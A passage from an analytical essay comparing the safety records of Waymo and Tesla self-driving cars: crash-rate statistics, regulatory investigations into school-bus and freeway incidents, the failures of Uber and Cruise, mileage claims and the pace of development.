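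More robotaxis could mean more traffic, and safer cars do not reduce the total number of crashes if they add enough driving. Waymo answers that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80 per cent for that to happen, which understates its own case. Its cars have 18 per cent of the human rate of injury crashes, so they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replace before injury crashes increased.

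### What a crash rate misses

Since late 2025 regulators have opened several inquiries into Waymo's driving, and most of them concern events in which nothing collided.

The longest-running issue involves school buses. Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around such a bus. Waymo issued a recall that December. A robotaxi recall can mean just a software update, and Waymo told NHTSA that it had already finished updating the fleet on 17 November.

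On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a software update had fixed how they behave around school buses. The cars could pass a bus after slowing down or stopping for it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

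Most incidents came after the update, so it did not end the problem. Whether it reduced the problem is unclear, because the fleet also drove more afterwards. To find out, NHTSA would need the number of violations per stopped bus the cars encountered, both before and after the update. The same rate for human drivers would show whether the cars do worse than people.

Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the illegal passes would not appear in a crash rate. They could still be dangerous. If one pass in a thousand struck a child, a fleet could make a hundred and still have about a 90 per cent chance of hitting nobody.

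In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, both opened investigations. A crash like this adds one pedestrian injury to Waymo's total, which is compared with the 93 expected from human drivers. The crash rate cannot show whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly outside a school.

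The published comparison does not cover the freeway problem. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled thousands of vehicles, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The federal filing described more than a dozen cases of cars entering these zones. Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Holt (2026) in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

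On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working.

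Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. But it also stopped freeway rides in every other market. To resume them in California, it must show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Neither incident would change Waymo's crash rate, because the cars hit nothing. Even a collision would not have counted in the comparison with human drivers, which covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison.

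On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

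## Which company's system is the one to measure against

People still measure other self-driving cars against Waymo's, even though California now bars its driverless cars from freeways. This is partly because of Waymo's mileage and published figures, and partly because two rivals collapsed. Tesla disputes Waymo's position. Tesla's customers drive far more miles with its software than Waymo's fleet does, though they have to watch the road, and Tesla now runs its own driverless taxis.

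### How Waymo came out ahead

Before crash rates could be compared properly, people usually judged who was ahead by test miles. Levin (2014) asked in *Google's driverless car* whether Google was leaving the carmakers behind, and credited it with hundreds of thousands of "accident-free test miles". Google later disclosed seven crashes up to May 2014, the month the article appeared. Levin added that other companies had logged such miles too. Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault and Nissan, was aiming for a driverless model in 2020.

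By 2016, comparing mileage put Google at a disadvantage. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have More Driving Experience Than Any Human* (Korosec, 2016) reports that Google's cars had driven 2 million autonomous miles, while Tesla's had driven more than 130 million on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system for highways. "There are miles and there are miles," Dmitri Dolgov replied, comparing freeway driving to practising scales on a piano and city driving to performing *Flight of the Bumblebee*. The roads did differ, but a person was also ready to take over during nearly all of Google's miles, so neither total showed what the software could do alone.

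In October 2018, Waymo announced in *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* that its cars had driven 10 million miles on public roads in 25 cities, including some in snowy Michigan.

Anthony Levandowski left Google's project in 2016 and founded Otto, a startup that Uber bought when it was six months old. Waymo sued both companies in February 2017. Waymo's *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber* alleged that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential design files six weeks before resigning and then wiped the laptop he used. A supplier had also sent Waymo, apparently by mistake, drawings of an Uber lidar circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own. Uber settled during the trial in February 2018 and gave Waymo a small stake in the company. The suit suggested that Waymo's hardware was worth copying, but it was not evidence of whose cars drove more safely.

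A month after the settlement, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber suspended its tests, and in December 2020 it agreed to hand its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then became Waymo's main rival. In 2023 it had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

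Uber and Cruise gave people good reasons to distrust them, but neither lost its standing because of its crash rate. An inattentive safety driver is a failure of the testing programme, and a regulator has to be able to believe a company's account of a crash. The IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 89 involving Waymo's, according to Carrier Management (2026), but they had no mileage for Cruise and so could not work out which company crashed more often per mile. Waymo became the reference system partly because it was still operating after the other two had stopped.

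### What people could measure

Tesla leads easily on supervised miles. Its customers had driven 6 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, by October 2025, according to VectorShift, a site that summarises company earnings calls. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver remains responsible and must keep watching.

Waymo leads in driverless miles, with 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. Tesla had nearly 2 million three months later. The closest competitor is probably China's Baidu, which reported in November 2025 that its Apollo Go robotaxis had driven more than 140 million kilometres (87 million miles) with no driver. American federal crash reports do not cover Chinese roads, so researchers cannot test Apollo Go with the method they used for Waymo.

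Published mileage is another reason to choose Waymo, which is the only major robotaxi operator in the United States that voluntarily releases driverless mileage data, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Because this criterion measures openness rather than good driving, a company with safer cars would fail it by keeping its mileage secret, but nobody outside that company could know that its cars were safer.

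For the same reason, Waymo is the only company with an independently calculated crash rate. The 2026 IIHS comparison supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. But Teoh and colleagues say their results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied, so the comparison cannot show whether Waymo's cars crash less often than Tesla's or the robotaxis of Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary.

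If supervised driving counts, Tesla covers the wider range of roads and weather. Its customers can use FSD far outside the areas that Waymo has mapped. By the end of September 2026, nine European Union countries had approved FSD, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Tencent report on Tesla's third quarter. Waymo has the wider range when nobody is at the wheel. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas, while most of Tesla's robotaxis run in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

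Tesla also has the stronger case on cost. In October 2024, its chief executive, Elon Musk, presented the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, and said it could cost less than $30,000, according to Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*. That figure was a forecast by someone with an interest in selling the car. A low price does not make a car safe, but it affects how much human driving the car could replace.

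Either company can have the larger fleet, depending on which vehicles are counted. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September, 67 per cent more than a year before. Its robotaxi fleet had only about 1,300 vehicles in early December, by the crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites. Waymo already had about 3,000 in February, according to *Advice, not control* (xnx, 2026), a forum discussion of a Waymo post.

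The right criterion depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to allow cars with nobody at the wheel needs driverless miles and a complete count of crashes, and Waymo has the most miles and the most complete count. An investor who wants to know which company will carry more passengers in ten years has reason to look at cost and manufacturing, where Tesla has a stronger case.

### Why a supervised mile and a driverless mile cannot share a table

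In October 2025, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the company's taxis had driven more than 250,000 miles in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat and 1 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area with a driver. Customers had driven another 6 billion miles while supervising the system, he said. Two months later, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles without a driver.

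Tesla leads Waymo by more than 60 to 1 in total miles, although Waymo leads by 384 to 1 in miles driven with an empty driver's seat. Even the second ratio understates Waymo's lead, because Tesla's Austin cars still carried a human safety monitor that December, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025).

Crash rates are even harder to combine, because the record of a supervised car, such as one of Google's test cars, depends on both the software and the driver. This table uses invented figures to show the effect.

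| | Supervised cars | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| The software alone would crash | once every 50,000 miles | once every 1 million miles |
| Share of crashes that a person in the car prevents | 98 per cent | none |
| Crashes on record | one every 2.5 million miles | one every 1 million miles |

The supervised cars' software is 20 times more likely to crash on a given mile, and without the drivers the cars' crash rate would rise fiftyfold. A table with only the last row would still make these cars look two and a half times safer.

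To correct the supervised record, a carmaker would have to replay its customers' takeovers in a simulator, as Google did with those of its safety drivers. It would also have to account for the roads where customers never turned the system on.

### Tesla's case

Dean gave the 96 million figure on X while promoting Waymo's post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Someone had asked how Waymo compared with Tesla, and Dean answered that he did not think Tesla had "anywhere near the volume of rider-only autonomous miles that Waymo has". Musk replied that "Waymo never really had a chance against Tesla" and that this would be obvious in hindsight, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *The Tesla vs. Waymo Battle Rages on with New Comments* (2025).

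Musk did not dispute Dean's number. He was making a forecast, which he had explained to investors that October. Tesla already had millions of cars on the road that would become self-driving "with a software update", and was making a couple of million more each year, according to VectorShift's transcript of the call. The cars rely on cameras, which are cheap, and the customers who supervise them supply driving data from all kinds of places. In this view, the software is the difficult part, and Tesla will already have the fleet when it works.

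If the update worked and the cars behind Tesla's 1.74 million subscriptions each drove themselves for 30 miles a day, they would pass Waymo's entire driverless total in less than a week. But Tesla states in a footnote to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that the present software, FSD (Supervised), requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

Musk's forecasts of how fast the service would spread have been too optimistic. In October 2025 he expected robotaxis in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of the year. By mid-December they served two, with employees on board in both. In January 2026 Tesla planned to add seven more areas by the end of June, including Phoenix and Miami, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Service in Miami began in July, when Tesla was still preparing to launch in Phoenix.

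On the July 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked why the fleet was still "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds". Elluswamy answered that growth in mileage was "literally exponential" but at an early stage. Musk said Tesla was going slowly for safety. According to the transcript published by AllMind, he said that if Tesla injured even one person, the news would go around the world and regulators would clamp down. Driverless mileage grew about fivefold between that call and the end of September, so Elluswamy's answer has proved more accurate than the earlier forecasts.

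Tesla also publishes safety figures for customers' cars, and claims that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) disputes this. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 950 crashes with an airbag deployment in the federal reports on Tesla's driver-assistance systems from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Subscriptions grew much less over the year, but they are a poor measure of miles driven, because subscribers may be using the system more. The share of driving off the highway also rose, from 36 to 42 per cent between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026, and city streets have more crashes per mile. The data are consistent with the software having become worse, but do not establish that it has.

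The reports of deaths are just as hard to interpret. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described further cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* and complained that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. Without the month's mileage, we can't tell whether four fatal crashes is many or few, because even a very good system will be running during some fatal crashes if it is in use on millions of cars.

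Even if the ninefold figure is right, it applies to software supervised by a driver. It could show that Tesla's customers are better off with FSD than without it, which would be valuable, but not that the cars could operate without drivers.

### Waymo's case

Waymo gave its answer in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). The post does not name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* matches several of the lessons to Tesla's decisions.

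In the last lesson, Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it drives alone a "false summit," a climbing term for a lower peak that looks like the top. Waymo argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because a human supervisor may unconsciously resolve situations that the software would otherwise have had to handle. For example, a driver who slows early for a confusing junction may prevent the software from making a mistake there. Google had made a similar decision years earlier, after its own employees stopped watching the road.

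Waymo also says that cameras are not enough without lidar and radar, and that radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that its models could see far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed. This is evidence that the extra sensors help a car see, but it doesn't show whether a car needs them to drive safely. Waymo's safety record can't settle that, because its driverless cars carry all three.

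A further objection to "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, is that engineers find it hard to tell why the network did what it did. Waymo therefore uses a separate safety system to check each of its driving software's proposed paths against physical limits and traffic law. Tesla has moved in the other direction. According to Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis*, in 2019 Tesla used neural networks only to recognise objects. It now relies on an end-to-end network. Waymo's check has clear limits, since its cars still passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes.

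Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026, and those cars run a modified version of FSD, its driver-assistance software. This already casts doubt on the literal claim that driver assistance cannot grow into driverless driving. But Waymo claims that this path cannot be *safe*, which can be judged only from the crash record of those cars.

Waymo has an interest in how this question is answered. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt favour a company with a long head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster route. Counting only driverless miles would be right for judging safety, but it would be circular as a test of who may start, because a newcomer has no driverless miles until it is allowed to operate without a driver.

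### Tesla's robotaxis so far

Tesla has announced its mileage in different terms at different times.

| Date | Tesla's figure | Who was in the car |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | more than 250,000 miles in Austin | a safety monitor, but nobody in the driver's seat |
| July 2026 | more than 380,000 "unsupervised" miles | no employee |
| 3 September 2026 | 1 million "unsupervised" miles | no employee |
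| End of September 2026 | nearly 2 million driverless miles | no employee |
| 2 December 2026 | more than 10 million "autonomous" miles | not stated |

*Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports the September milestone. Kothari notes that Tesla did not explain whether the December figure includes supervised rides or testing. If all 10 million miles were driverless, the fleet must have averaged nearly 900,000 miles a week since the end of September, more than three times its pace in that month. A fleet of 1,300 cars could do that at about 100 miles per car per day. But the simpler explanation is that the total includes supervised rides. In July Tesla's total of paid miles was about 2.4 million, according to EVWire, and at most a sixth of them can have been unsupervised.

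Even by the lower figures, Tesla started fast. Waymo began regular driverless trips in October 2017, and its study covered 7.1 million driverless miles about six years later. Tesla reached its first 2 million in about eight months. It could learn from what Waymo had already shown to be possible, though it still had to make its own software work.

In July Tesla said its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The word "notable" limits the claim, as "under computer control" limited Google's in 2012. By Motorhead's count of the federal reports, Tesla's driverless cars had three crashes in May and three more in June. The distance was also short. At the rate of police-recorded crashes that IIHS found for human drivers, an average driver would have about a one-in-five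 chance of covering 380,000 miles without such a crash.

Motorhead counts 24 crashes by Tesla's driverless cars up to the end of September, or about 12 per million miles, with a 95 per cent interval from 8 to 18. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 per million in the IIHS sample. That sample dates from before the federal damage thresholds, so the real gap may be wider. But Tesla's service is new, and the two figures cover different cities and years.

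It is harder to tell whether Tesla's robotaxis are less safe than people, as Motorhead's headline claims. Human drivers would have about eight police-recorded crashes in 2 million miles. Tesla's cars did worse than people if more than eight of their 24 crashes were serious enough for a police report, and better if fewer were. At least one sent someone to hospital, but nobody has yet sorted the crashes as the IIHS researchers sorted Waymo's.

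The Cybercab's record shows why crashes in driverless service should be separated from crashes in testing. It had eight crashes in the two months after its service began in Austin on 3 September, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Only four happened in driverless taxi service, all at about 5 miles per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board, so they are relevant to judging the test programme but should not be included in a driverless crash rate.

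Motorhead reports that an employee was steering the car remotely in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, four of them after the car had stopped or been unable to continue. Tesla still reported its automation as engaged. Such miles are driverless in that the driver's seat is empty, but the software is not driving. Motorhead found no similar case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

Waymo's remote staff give advice, and there are too few of them to do much more. According to the forum discussion, Waymo had about 70 on duty at a time in February, when its cars drove some 4 million miles a week. If all 70 drove around the clock at 25 miles per hour, they would cover only 7 per cent of that distance.

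### How long a demonstration takes to become a product

People also cite Google's project as a precedent when they debate how soon AI will be able to do most of the work that people do. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, did so in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled that around 2014 one of Google's cars drove him through Palo Alto without a mistake. He thought then that the technology was very close, but it still took years to become a service.

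Karpathy calls the work in between a "march of nines". A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has two, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. Put as a formula,

**time needed = time per nine × log₁₀(present failure rate ÷ required failure rate)**

A car that fails once every 100 miles can give a perfect demonstration. To fail only once every million miles, it has to become 10,000 times more reliable. That takes four more "nines" of reliability, each of which cuts the failure rate tenfold. Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. At two years per nine, the car would need eight years.

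Dolgov similarly said in 2016 that Google had solved the first 90 per cent of the problem within two years and had spent most of its time since then on the rest, which included construction zones, cyclists' hand signals and emergency vehicles. In a later interview, summarised in Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, he put a working demonstration at no more than 1 per cent of the work. The figures are compatible because the 90 per cent refers to situations the car can handle and the 1 per cent refers to effort.

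The project's own data fit the steady march less well. Google's simulated contacts fell from one every 6,600 miles in late 2014 to one every 74,000 in 2015, a more than tenfold drop, or over one nine, in about a year. At that pace, contacts would have fallen to about one every 800,000 miles after another year, far fewer than Brad Templeton's estimate for human drivers. Yet the public service did not open until October 2020. Progress may have slowed, or the cars may have moved to harder roads, as Urmson had warned. Waymo had to prepare a business as well as software.

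How long Google's project took depends on which milestone counts as the finish. Its cars completed their ten difficult routes in mid-2010. They began driving regularly without a safety driver seven years after that, and a public service opened ten years after the routes were completed, close to the 2020 launch that Google was hoping for in 2016. After sixteen years, the service still covers only selected cities. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was nowhere near done, because even Waymo had few cars and they were not economical.

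The tools also changed. Karpathy has recalled that in 2017 Tesla had only two people training neural networks, on a computer under a desk. Google's early software used many small models for separate tasks, which Waymo has since replaced with a few large ones. So some of the delay was spent waiting for better machine learning, and a project that starts with today's methods may not have to repeat that wait. Tesla is only partial evidence for this, because its robotaxis expanded quickly in 2026 but Musk had been promising self-driving cars for about a decade.

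Thirumalai's argument against shortcuts suggests a stronger objection. He told Axios that AI in the physical world has no button to refresh or reload and has to live with the consequences of a mistake. In much other work, a bad result can be thrown away before it does harm. A programmer can test code and discard it, so software that writes good code nine times out of ten is already a useful product, while a car that completes nine trips out of ten is not. Karpathy replies that serious software is also a critical domain, where one error can do great damage. That is true of a bank's payment system, but the ten years between Google's demonstration and Waymo's public service are a poor guide for work that someone can easily check before using it.
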